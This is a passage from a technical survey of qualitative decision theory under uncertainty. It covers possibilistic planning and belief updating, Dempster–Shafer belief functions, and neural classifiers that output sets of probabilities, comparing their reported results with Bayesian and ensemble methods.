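Because the bad outcome has a possibility of only 0.4, it cannot lower the pessimistic value below 0.6. If it were fully possible, the value would be 0.2, the same as under a plain worst-case rule. The criterion is therefore less cautious than that rule. But the value would still be 0.6 if the bad outcome had utility 0, so a nuisance and a disaster count the same when they are equally implausible. Fargier and colleagues say that people generally prefer the pessimistic criterion because decision makers tend to be cautious, and Sabbadin and colleagues suggest using the optimistic one to break ties.

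Both criteria have an axiomatic foundation like the one Savage gave expected utility. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (1998), show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, some of them Savage's own, acts as if it had a possibility distribution and a utility function and used the optimistic criterion. A mirror-image set of axioms gives the pessimistic criterion. The dispute with Bayesians therefore has to be about which axioms an agent should satisfy, since theorems of this type exist for possibility as well as probability.

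The criteria require more than separate orderings of plausibility and utility. In the example, the calculation compares 0.6, which comes from a grade of plausibility, with 0.2, which is a utility. An engineer must therefore place "fairly implausible" and "rather poor" on one scale, an assumption that Sabbadin and colleagues state explicitly. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* that experts could supply this scale by comparing gambles with sure results. They also note that engineers can estimate probabilities, but not possibilities, by simulating a process many times.

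Fargier and colleagues describe a rule for engineers who can't build a common scale, in which the preferred action is the one more likely to turn out better than the other. The resulting rankings can be awkward because A may rank equal to B and B equal to C, but A above C.

### Planning with maximum and minimum

A possibilistic MDP has a possibility $\pi(s'\mid s,a)$ for each transition and a grade for how satisfactory each state is. The possibility of a whole course of events is that of its least possible step. With the pessimistic criterion, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is

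$$V(s)=\max_a \min_{s'} \max\big(1-\pi(s'\mid s,a),\,V(s')\big)$$

and with the optimistic one it is

$$V(s)=\max_a \max_{s'} \min\big(\pi(s'\mid s,a),\,V(s')\big)$$

In the optimistic version, the minimum has taken the place of multiplication and the maximum that of addition.

Suppose that in the four-cell corridor the intended move has possibility 1 and the opposite move 0.3. The goal in cell 3 has value 1, the other cells start at 0, and the robot may stay at the goal once it arrives. After one pass of the pessimistic equation, cells 2 and 4 have the value 0.7. After the second pass, cell 1 also has the value 0.7, and further passes change nothing. Unlike values calculated from probabilities, these do not depend on the distance to the goal, and the robot's ability to try again after a slip does not raise them.

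In *A possibilistic model for qualitative sequential decision problems under uncertainty in partially observable environments*, Sabbadin (1999) warns that the starting values matter, unlike in an ordinary MDP. If every cell in the corridor started at 1, they would all stay at 1.

The values may also fail to identify a good policy. Once cell 1 has reached 0.7, going west from cell 2 is worth 0.7, the same as going east. A robot that went west from cell 2 and east from cell 1 would move back and forth between them until it slipped. Drougard and colleagues found that earlier algorithms could return a policy with this kind of fault. Their algorithm changes a state's action only when the state's value rises, so it would keep east as the action for cell 2. They prove that this gives an optimal policy under the optimistic criterion, but say that a proof for the pessimistic criterion seems hard.

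### Updating a possibilistic belief

When the agent can't see the state, its belief $\beta$ is a possibility distribution over states. After an action, the agent predicts the grade of each next state and combines it with the possibility of what it then observes:

$$\beta_a(s')=\max_s \min\big(\pi(s'\mid s,a),\beta(s)\big), \qquad j(s')=\min\big(\pi(o\mid s',a),\beta_a(s')\big)$$

The state or states with the highest $j$ get grade 1, and every other state keeps its $j$ as its new grade.

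Suppose the obstacle sensor from the earlier example gives a false alarm with possibility 0.4. The robot begins in total ignorance, with possibility 1 for both "obstacle" and "clear". One alarm leaves "obstacle" at 1 and lowers "clear" to 0.4. The robot therefore learns from its first observation, whereas an agent that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 never learns.

A second alarm changes nothing because the smaller of 0.4 and 0.4 is still 0.4, and the same is true of any further alarms. Only a more reliable reading has an effect. If the robot moves closer, to where the sensor misses an obstacle with possibility only 0.1, and gets no alarm, the joint grades are 0.1 for "obstacle" and 0.4 for "clear". Raising the larger grade to 1 leaves "clear" at 1 and "obstacle" at 0.1, so this one reading reverses the belief. If the robot had instead got no alarm from further away, where the sensor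 misses an obstacle with possibility 0.6, the belief would not have changed.

The number of possible beliefs is finite because the scale has finitely many grades. This was a large part of the appeal for Sabbadin, since an ordinary POMDP has infinitely many beliefs. The number can still be enormous, because $k$ grades and $n$ states give $k^n-(k-1)^n$ beliefs. Drougard and colleagues consider a robot on a 3 by 3 grid that has to work out which of two situations it is in. That makes 18 states, and with five grades there are more than 3.7 trillion beliefs. However, the robot always knows its own position, so it needs a belief only about the two situations. There are nine such beliefs for each of the nine cells, or 81 combinations.

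### The two-target experiment

Drougard and colleagues tested this planner in 2013 on a simulated 10 by 10 grid. The robot starts in one corner, and the two nearest corners hold targets A and B. It must reach A but doesn't know which target is which. At every step it photographs both, and its software labels each as A or B. Reaching A earns a reward of 100, minus 1 for each step on the way. The robot finds out which target it has reached when it arrives, so going to B first delays it.

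They gave a standard probabilistic planner a sensor model in which a label is right with probability $\tfrac12(1+e^{-d/10})$ at distance $d$, which is 1 at the target and about 0.70 from nine cells away. In the possibilistic model, a correct label is always fully possible, and the possibility of a wrong one rises with distance. But in the simulated world, labels were wrong more often than right whenever the robot was more than four cells from both targets.

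Averaged over 10,000 simulations, the false sensor model reduced the probabilistic robot's reward more than the bad labels reduced the possibilistic robot's. Both robots started far from the targets and got misleading labels. The probabilistic robot treated each label as new evidence and headed for the wrong target. Near that target it got good labels, which gradually corrected its belief, and it turned round. It then had to cross the region of bad labels again, which gradually reversed the correction, and it could lose a lot of time repeating this loop. The possibilistic robot reversed its belief as soon as it got a more reliable label and ignored the less reliable ones on the way to the other target.

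When the distant labels were almost always wrong, the probabilistic robot's reward rose again, because it reached the wrong target faster and found out the truth there. The possibilistic robot also did better than the probabilistic one when both robots started with a strong but false belief about the targets and distant labels were wrong 80 per cent of the time.

This is weak evidence against probability. The probabilistic robot's model assumed that distant labels were right at least two times in three, which was false, and the robot had no way to revise that assumption. A Bayesian could have put a prior on the camera's long-range reliability, and the robot might then have detected that the labels changed as it came closer. The possibilistic model was vaguer, but its assumption that nearer pictures are more reliable was true in the simulation. If the camera had worked worst at close range,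 the same assumption would have made the robot rely most on its worst readings. Drougard and colleagues left a comparison with POMDPs that use sets of probabilities for future work. That comparison would have shown whether the advantage came from possibility theory or from not trusting the exact numbers.

### A faster planner

A year later, Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams*, argued that possibility theory can also simplify planning when the probabilities are known. Their planner, PPUDD, stores values in a decision diagram, a graph that merges all states with the same value. A probabilistic planner adds and multiplies, which keeps producing new numbers, so few states may share a value and be merged. PPUDD instead takes maximums and minimums, which only return grades already on the scale, so its diagrams tend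 to stay small.

They compared PPUDD with SPUDD, a probabilistic planner that also uses diagrams, on a series of planning competition problems in which a robot crosses a grid and may vanish at any move. SPUDD ran out of memory at the sixth problem, and PPUDD was faster by orders of magnitude. To use PPUDD, they had to turn the probabilities into possibilities, which they did in two ways. The first raised the more probable result of each move to grade 1 and kept the other result's probability as its grade. The second, more cautious translation always gave vanishing grade 1. With the second, the robot reached the goal about as often as it did with SPUDD on the problems SPUDD could solve. With the first, its successful trips were shorter, but it vanished more often. Whoever chooses the translation is therefore also choosing how much risk the robot takes.

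They also tried RockSample, in which a rover with a noisy long-range sensor collects valuable rocks. APPL, an approximate probabilistic planner, ran out of memory on the eighth problem. When they gave APPL only as much computing time as PPUDD needed, it collected less reward than PPUDD, which solved a rough model exactly while APPL solved the exact model approximately. A Bayesian can accept this result, because the experiment still used the true probabilities to judge which policy was better.

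### Ties between unequal plans

The small number of grades that makes PPUDD fast also makes many plans look equal. Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy, in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2000), point out that one of Dubois and Prade's axioms has the strange consequence that losing $1,000 for certain is no worse than a gamble whose two results, losing $1,000 and winning $1,000,000, are fully possible. The pessimistic criterion assigns both options the value of the loss, although the gamble can only turn out the same or better.

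Ben Amor and colleagues call this the drowning effect and show it in a plan with several steps. The owner of a start-up is rich but unknown, a state with utility 0.5. Saving normally keeps the owner in that state, but with possibility 0.2 the owner becomes poor, which has utility 0.3. Advertising is certain to make the owner rich and famous, with utility 0.7, and the worst that can happen afterwards is a return to being rich and unknown. A plan is only as good as the worst state it passes through, so neither plan can score above 0.5. The risk of poverty doesn't lower the score for saving, because its low possibility makes it count as 0.8. Both plans therefore score 0.5 under both criteria, although advertising is clearly better.

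To make finer distinctions, Giang and Shenoy's *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2001) gives each outcome a pair of numbers, treating it as a small gamble between the best and worst results. The optimistic and pessimistic criteria are special cases of this method, but Weng's *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2005) shows that it still makes too few distinctions. With eleven grades and five outcomes, an action could have any of 61,051 possibility distributions, but the method has only 21 values to assign to them.

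Lexicographic refinements break the ties by comparing more than one number. For each course of events a plan allows, the planner lists the grades of all its states and steps from lowest to highest. For the start-up over two steps, the best course under advertising gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1 and the best under saving gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Both lists start with 0.5, but advertising has the higher second number, so it wins. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that with this method a plan that is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere always ranks higher.

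The number of courses to compare grows exponentially with the number of steps. The practical version keeps only a few of the most important courses, which takes polynomial time but can still leave some ties.

A companion paper, *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (2018), also by Ben Amor and colleagues, shows that the refined criteria are equivalent to maximising expected utility with "big-stepped" numbers, which are so far apart that no quantity of smaller ones can outweigh a larger one. This addresses the worry that the refinements are arbitrary. It also helps the Bayesian case, since an agent using the refined criteria behaves just like a Bayesian agent with extreme probabilities and utilities.

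### Small gains and repeated evidence

Possibility theory combines values by taking maximums and minimums, so it can't add up rewards. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot a minute on every trip, but it is fully possible that the robot will scuff a door on one of them. The pessimistic value of the shortcut is the value of a scuffed door, whether the robot makes ten trips or ten thousand. In RockSample, where each good rock earns 10 points, Drougard and colleagues had to add a counter to the state because they couldn't sum the rewards.

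Supporters can reply that an ordering doesn't specify how many saved minutes make up for a scuffed door, so a planner that adds up minutes and scuffs is using numbers nobody gave it. That is right if the engineers have only an ordering, but they usually have more than that for a robot with a battery, a timetable and a repair bill.

If the utilities are real quantities and only the uncertainty is expressed in grades, the planner can use a Choquet integral. This starts from the lowest utility and adds each increase to the next utility, multiplied by the necessity of getting at least that higher utility. For the action with the good and the bad outcome, it gives $0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.68$. If the bad outcome had utility 0, the result would fall to 0.6, so the planner now takes into account how bad that outcome is. But Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best plan under this criterion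 is NP-hard, because combining the best subplans no longer always gives the best plan. With the ordinary pessimistic criterion, a planner can find the best plan in polynomial time by working backwards through the decision tree.

Possibility theory's treatment of repeated evidence is harder to judge. Its rule in effect always assumes the worst, that further readings of the same quality add nothing. If the obstacle sensor makes independent errors, three alarms are much better evidence than one, and a robot that ignores the last two wastes information. If the errors have a common cause, such as a reflective floor, the second and third alarms may add nothing, and ignoring them avoids overconfidence. The two-target robot benefited from ignoring repetition because its distant labels were bad in the same way every time. A Bayesian can include a common cause in the model and weight the readings accordingly,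 but that takes knowledge the designers may not have.

### Possibility as a quantity

In numerical possibility theory, the grades are quantities and an agent can multiply them. Houssineau (2018), in *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures*, uses them for things that are fixed but unknown, and keeps probability for chance. In his example, someone picks a die from a box of differently biased dice and throws it. The throw is random, but there may be no sensible frequency with which that person picks each die. If $f(\theta)$ is the possibility of die $\theta$, and $p_\theta(A)$ the probability of a result $A$ with that die, the grade of $A$ is

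$$\overline{P}(A)=\max_\theta f(\theta)\,p_\theta(A)$$

Suppose one die shows a six with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/2. If both dice are fully possible, a six has grade 1/2. If the second die has possibility 0.4, the grade falls to 0.2. Houssineau suggests reading the grade as the highest probability one would be willing to give the event, that is, an upper probability.

To learn, the agent multiplies each value's grade by the probability of the observation given that value, then rescales the grades so that the largest is 1. Suppose it knows nothing about a car's mass, and a scale with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 kg shows 1010 kg. Then 1010 kg has grade 1, while 990 and 1030 kg each have grade 0.61. The agent can start by giving grade 1 to every number on an infinite line, whereas no probability distribution can be uniform there, because its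 total would be infinite. The agent's best estimate is the value with the highest grade, and this doesn't depend on how the engineers describe the quantity. For example, the best estimate of a cube's volume is always the cube of the best estimate of its side.

Recent work applies this version to statistics and machine learning. *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty* (2024) uses it in a standard method for tracking a changing system from noisy measurements. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) combines it with probability for a learner that chooses which examples to ask about. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) adapts a common way of approximating Bayesian posteriors by replacing integration with maximisation. *Possibilistic Predictive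 Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) applies possibility functions to the predictions of neural networks. All four papers concern estimation or prediction, not planning.

Multiplication also lets repeated evidence accumulate. With the sensor that is right four times in five, a robot that starts in total ignorance gives "clear" a possibility of 0.25 after one alarm and 0.016 after three. But these grades are no longer upper probabilities in the strict sense. Total ignorance allowed every starting probability for an obstacle, including 0.2, and a Bayesian who starts there still gives "clear" a probability of 0.06 after three alarms, nearly four times the robot's grade. If the robot updated every starting probability separately, the maximum would stay at 1 and it would learn nothing. Houssineau's rule lets the robot learn, but it no longer guarantees that the probability is at most the grade,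 and that guarantee is what made upper probabilities attractive to a cautious agent.

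## Belief functions and neural networks that report ignorance

Necessity in possibility theory is a special case of the belief function, a more general measure of support. Arthur Dempster introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976. More recently, some machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to output belief functions, so that a classifier can show when it has too little evidence to classify an input.

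### Mass on sets of outcomes

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among single outcomes, whereas a mass function $m$ divides it among sets of outcomes. The mass on a set is the part of the evidence that supports the set without favouring any of its members. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar et al., 2023) gives the example of a die with faces 1 and 2 covered. An observer who sees a covered face on top knows only that the result is 1 or 2, so the set {1, 2} has mass 1/3 and each of the other four faces has mass 1/6. Mathematicians call such a set-valued result a random set.

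The belief in an event $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside it. Its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it:

$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B), \qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)$$

Suppose a car's camera picks up a blurred shape that could be a pedestrian, a cyclist or a road sign. The evidence puts mass 0.5 on "pedestrian", 0.1 on "sign" and 0.4 on the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. (The masses are those of a three-class example from Manchingal and colleagues.)

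| Event | Mass | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sign | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cyclist or sign | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Belief and plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, which contains every distribution that assigns each event a probability at least as high as its belief. In this example, the set contains every distribution that assigns 0.1 to the sign and between 0.5 and 0.9 to the pedestrian.

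Some credal sets can't be represented by a belief function. Miranda gives a credal set over three outcomes whose corners are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Each outcome has a lower probability of 0.2, and each pair of outcomes has a lower probability of 0.6. A belief function that matched these values would have to assign mass 0.2 to each outcome and 0.2 to each pair, for a total of 1.2, but masses must sum to 1. An agent that uses belief functions therefore can't express some states of uncertainty that credal sets can.

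The last column of the table shows how Philippe Smets proposed to make decisions. The agent divides the mass of each set equally among its members, so the 0.4 on {pedestrian, cyclist} becomes 0.2 for each. This gives the pignistic probability (from the Latin for a bet), which the agent uses to maximise expected utility.

This conversion brings back the problem with uniform priors. If all the mass is on the full list of three objects, the pedestrian gets a probability of 1/3, but it would get 1/4 if the engineers had listed two kinds of sign separately. The conversion also removes the behaviour that led Ellsberg to doubt expected utility. A belief function describes Ellsberg's urn exactly, with mass 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, and an agent that ranks bets by belief makes the common choices. The pignistic probability is 1/3 for every colour, so an agent that uses it is indifferent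 between red and black.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's objection

Dempster's rule combines two independent pieces of evidence. It multiplies the mass of each set in the first by the mass of each set in the second, and assigns the product to the outcomes the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest:

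$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Suppose the earlier obstacle sensor is right four times in five because it works 60 per cent of the time and reports at random otherwise. An alarm then puts mass 0.6 on "obstacle" and 0.4 on the set {obstacle, clear}, because an alarm from a malfunctioning sensor carries no information. After two alarms the belief in an obstacle is $1-0.4^2=0.84$, and after three it is 0.94.

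As with Houssineau's possibilistic rule, the robot can start from total ignorance and still learn, but its belief is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the probability. For example, a Bayesian who starts with a probability of 0.1 for an obstacle reaches only 0.88 after the same three alarms.

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to the rule in 1979. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first is 99 per cent sure of meningitis, the second is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so the conflict $K$ is 0.9999 and rescaling gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

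| Mass on | First doctor | Second doctor | Dempster's rule | With a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. The first doctor has absolutely ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. A Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers as likelihoods would reach the same conclusion. Shafer's remedy is to discount each source by moving some of its mass to the full set, to allow for the chance that the source is unreliable. The last column shows the result of a 10 per cent discount. Even a 1 per cent discount lowers the mass on the tumour to about 0.015.

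Others changed the rule. Ronald Yager assigned the conflict to the full set, which gives the tumour a mass of 0.0001 and leaves the agent almost totally ignorant. Smets left the conflict on the empty set to indicate that the true diagnosis may be missing from the list.

Discounting is a convincing answer to Zadeh's example, since no real doctor is infallible. The requirement of independence is harder to satisfy. If both doctors relied on the same faulty scan, the rule would count that evidence twice.

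### The argument for Epistemic AI

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that learned models should output sets of probabilities or random sets instead of single distributions. The group includes Fabio Cuzzolin, who has worked on belief functions for many years. In their approach, which they call Epistemic AI, a model should start from complete ignorance about the task and use its limited data only to reduce that ignorance.

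In their example, the probability of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack of cards is 1/52, but an unknown pack might have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. They raise the familiar objections to choosing a prior and averaging over it. They also argue that probability handles incomplete observations badly, because it has to divide support among single outcomes even when the evidence supports only a set of outcomes.

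The covered die shows the limits of the last argument. An observer who knows that the die is fair knows that face 1 has a probability of 1/6, even if nobody can see that face. The mass function omits this knowledge, giving face 1 a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3. Sets are more useful when the observer has no such knowledge about the covered faces.

Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical Bayesian models can represent epistemic uncertainty and might solve some of these problems. They object that such models take too much computation when there are many variables or the possibilities aren't known in advance. They don't propose abandoning Bayesian methods. Much of their case therefore depends on whether networks that output sets work better in practice, with a reasonable amount of computation.

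### How the classifiers work

An ordinary image classifier outputs one probability for each class. A random-set network, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) first proposed, also outputs degrees of belief for sets of classes. Ten classes have 1,024 possible sets and a hundred classes have about $10^{30}$, so Manchingal and colleagues select a limited number of sets before training.

To do this, they run the training images through an already trained network, reduce its internal description of each image to three numbers, and fit an ellipsoid around 95 per cent of the points in each class. The ellipsoids of classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, overlap. The new network gets an output for each single class and for each of the sets of classes whose ellipsoids overlap most. They use 20 such sets for ten classes, 200 for a hundred and 3,000 for a thousand.

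During training, the target for a picture of a cat is 1 for every set that contains "cat" and 0 for every other set. The loss uses binary cross-entropy to penalise each output according to how far it is from its target. It also penalises negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1. If the trained network still produces negative masses, Manchingal and colleagues set them to zero and give any remaining mass to the set of all classes. They then calculate pignistic probabilities and choose the most probable class.

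None of the targets expresses ignorance, so it isn't obvious why the network's outputs do. Binary cross-entropy is lowest on average when the output for a set equals the true probability that the object belongs to it. A network that learned those probabilities perfectly would put all its mass on single classes. Mass on {cat, dog} appears only if the output for the pair is greater than the sum of the outputs for "cat" and "dog". Mass on sets of several classes therefore reflects imperfect learning. It may well be greater for unfamiliar images, but nothing in the training ties it to the number of similar images the network has seen.

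There are several ways to build a credal classifier, which outputs a set of distributions. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe one, the credal wrapper, in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for comparing such methods. The wrapper starts from a deep ensemble, here ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. The credal set contains every distribution within those limits.

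To get a single prediction, the wrapper starts each class's probability at its lower limit and moves them all the same fraction of the way towards their upper limits, until they sum to 1. If the intervals for three classes are 0.5–0.8, 0.1–0.3 and 0.1–0.2, the fraction is one half and the prediction is 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15.

Other methods train several Bayesian networks with different priors, or keep only models that explain the training data nearly as well as the best one. In most of these, the width of the credal set depends on how much the trained models disagree. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much training data resembles the new image. Their method, CreWare, gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its similarity to the new image, then adds the weights to get the total evidence $e$.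 The set contains every distribution within a distance of $\log(1/\alpha)/e$ from the local class frequencies, where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Halving $e$ therefore doubles the permitted distance. Basing the width on the amount of evidence is closer to the original purpose of credal sets, but the result depends on how well the network measures similarity.

### Comparisons with Bayesian networks and ensembles

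Manchingal and colleagues tested the random-set network against two Bayesian networks, two ensemble methods and a standard network. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show how well each model's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) or of landscapes and buildings (Intel Image). A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 50 is no better than guessing.

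| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Detecting SVHN | Detecting Intel Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5 | 0.048 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 92.7 | 0.048 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Epistemic neural network (ensemble) | 91.6 | 0.056 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Bayesian, Laplace bridge | 90.0 | 0.059 | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Bayesian, function space | 80.3 | 0.052 | 80.6 | 74.3 |
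| Standard network | 92.1 | 0.067 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

The random-set network also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, at 79.9 per cent compared with 78.8 for the deep ensemble. Its calibration error was 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the ensemble. Neither method was much better than guessing at detecting images from ImageNet-O, a collection of deliberately difficult unfamiliar images, where the random-set network scored 60 and the ensemble scored 55.

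These are good results for a single network. However, Manchingal and colleagues were testing their own method, and they deliberately didn't tune each competitor separately. They trained every model from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with the same learning-rate schedule, except on ImageNet, where all models started from pre-trained weights. They considered this fairer than giving some models more training, and acknowledge that the competitors' results may differ from those in the original papers. A common schedule can still suit some methods better than others. One of the Bayesian networks was 12 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, which suggests that the schedule suited it badly. Manchingal and colleagues also studied how the number of sets and the weights of the penalties affected their own method on CIFAR-10.

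The reported running times need similar care. The random-set network took 1.9 milliseconds per image, the same as a standard network, while the deep ensemble took 13 seconds. An ensemble of five networks of that size should take about five times as long as one, or roughly 10 milliseconds, so most of the difference probably comes from how the ensemble was run.

The detection scores in the table are computed from single probability distributions, not from sets. Manchingal and colleagues converted each belief function into pignistic probabilities and measured how evenly these were spread. They treated the competitors similarly, averaging the predictions of each Bayesian network or ensemble into one distribution. The conversion doesn't clearly favour either side, because both lose information about ignorance. A Bayesian has no reason to dispute the result, which is that training on sets of classes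 can produce a better single distribution.

Manchingal and colleagues also measured the width of the interval between the lower and upper probability of the most likely class. It averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10, 0.26 on the house numbers and 0.59 on the landscapes and buildings, so the sets were larger for unfamiliar images. With ImageNet the widths were nearly the same, 0.24 for familiar images and 0.27 for unfamiliar ones.

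Hofman and colleagues, mostly at LMU Munich, provide a test from outside the Epistemic AI group, although some of them have also invented credal methods. In their first test, on ImageNet, a model could decline to classify the images it was least sure about. A single ordinary network was hard to beat. The methods that did beat it included both credal sets and distributions over distributions, and they suggest that how the ensemble is built matters more than the choice between the two. The results were similar for detecting unfamiliar images, where a deep ensemble and a credal method were both among the methods that clearly beat the single network.

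In a third test, the models chose which examples to have labelled next. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles and two credal methods built from the same kind of ensemble clearly beat a single network. Most of the advantage came from having several networks, since the ensembles matched the best single-network strategy even when they chose examples at random. On tables of numerical data, no method beat the simple rule of choosing the examples whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities.

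Löhr and colleagues found large differences among credal methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CreWare scored 98.0 for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, the credal wrapper scored 97.1, and a credal set built from Bayesian networks with ten different priors scored 89.2. When they corrupted images of blood cells by increasing amounts, the models' accuracy fell sharply. CreWare's sets grew substantially, but the sets from the six earlier credal methods barely grew. So a classifier that outputs a set can still be overconfident about unfamiliar images.

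A more direct test, possible for images that many people have labelled, is whether the set contains the right distribution. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images, and the share of people who chose each class can stand in for the true probabilities. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) and Hofman and colleagues both find that a classifier can include the right distribution more often only by making its sets larger. These tests evaluate the sets themselves, but the human labels measure how ambiguous an image is, so the tests provide little evidence about images unlike the training data.

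### Ignorance that doesn't shrink with data

Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018, also draws on belief functions. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. If it outputs 8 for "cat" and 0 for both "dog" and "bird", adding 1 to each gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 9, 1 and 1. The probability of a cat is then 9/11, and the reported ignorance is the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters, 3/11. With no evidence at all, the ignorance is 1. The method needs only one pass through a single network, so it takes little compute and is popular.

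Each training image has only one label, and the probability of that label depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. Parameters of 900, 100 and 100 give the same mean as 9, 1 and 1, so the labels don't determine how much evidence the network should report. That amount depends on the loss function its designers choose.

With some losses, the reported ignorance disappears too easily. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to users' clicks, cites proofs that evidential losses are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) proves that with other losses, the reported ignorance about familiar data can stay constant even with unlimited data. In an experiment, larger training sets raised accuracy but hardly changed the reported ignorance. Jürgens,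 Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that these measures of ignorance are relative and not absolute, so one might show that the network is less sure about one image than another, but not how much it knows about either.

Supporters of the method mostly accept this and defend it as a heuristic that gives a useful proxy for uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* adds a term to the loss that rewards spreading confidence over several explanations, and stops training early so that the distribution doesn't collapse. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that the network also can't learn from examples for which it reports no evidence, and develops modified versions of the method. The tests by Hofman and colleagues count against the two older evidential methods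 they included, even as heuristics. Both did worse than a single ordinary network at deciding when not to answer, and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

Supporters of Epistemic AI criticise evidential deep learning on the same grounds. But random-set networks also learn from one label per image, so they need the same experiment with training sets of increasing size.

### Language models

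A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a thesis with the same title as the 2022 paper, adapts the random-set method to Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. At each step, the adapted model predicts a belief function over tokens, converts it to probabilities and draws the next token from them. A vocabulary of thousands of tokens has too many subsets to handle individually, so the method groups similar tokens. The uncertainty of a sentence is the average width of the intervals for its tokens. Manchingal tested the method on two sets of questions, CoQA and OBQA.

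An average over tokens may not measure what a user cares about. A model can split its probability between "big" and "large" when no fact is in doubt, and it can give high probability to every word of a false sentence. Semantic entropy avoids the first problem by generating several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. Hofman and colleagues present this method as an illustration in their 2026 package, but it uses ordinary probabilities, and they don't compare it with a method based on sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* tests credal sets on language using ChaosNLI, in which many people judged how one sentence relates to another. This is a classification task with only a few possible answers, so it is much easier than writing text.

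### From single predictions to plans

Nearly all of these tests score one prediction at a time. In their paper on Epistemic AI, Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that measuring uncertainty remains difficult in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Existing methods have had practical success but lack a sound theoretical basis and convergence guarantees. They mention Bayesian POMDPs and POMDPs with sets of transition probabilities, but add that comprehensive extensions to uncertain observations and rewards "are still lacking".

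A planner would also have to combine a classifier's outputs over time. It can't simply apply Dempster's rule to the outputs from thirty photographs of the same blurred shape, because those outputs aren't independent.

Löhr and colleagues offer a rare test with several steps, in which a simulated car can take a safe detour or a shorter route through three hazardous cells. The shorter route has a better average reward but ends in a crash about 27 per cent of the time. Three agents plan from a fixed record in which each hazardous cell appears only a few times. The first uses the observed crash frequencies and maximises expected reward. The second uses the same frequencies but tries to improve its average result in the worst share of cases. The third has the same aim as the second but uses a credal set of crash probabilities.

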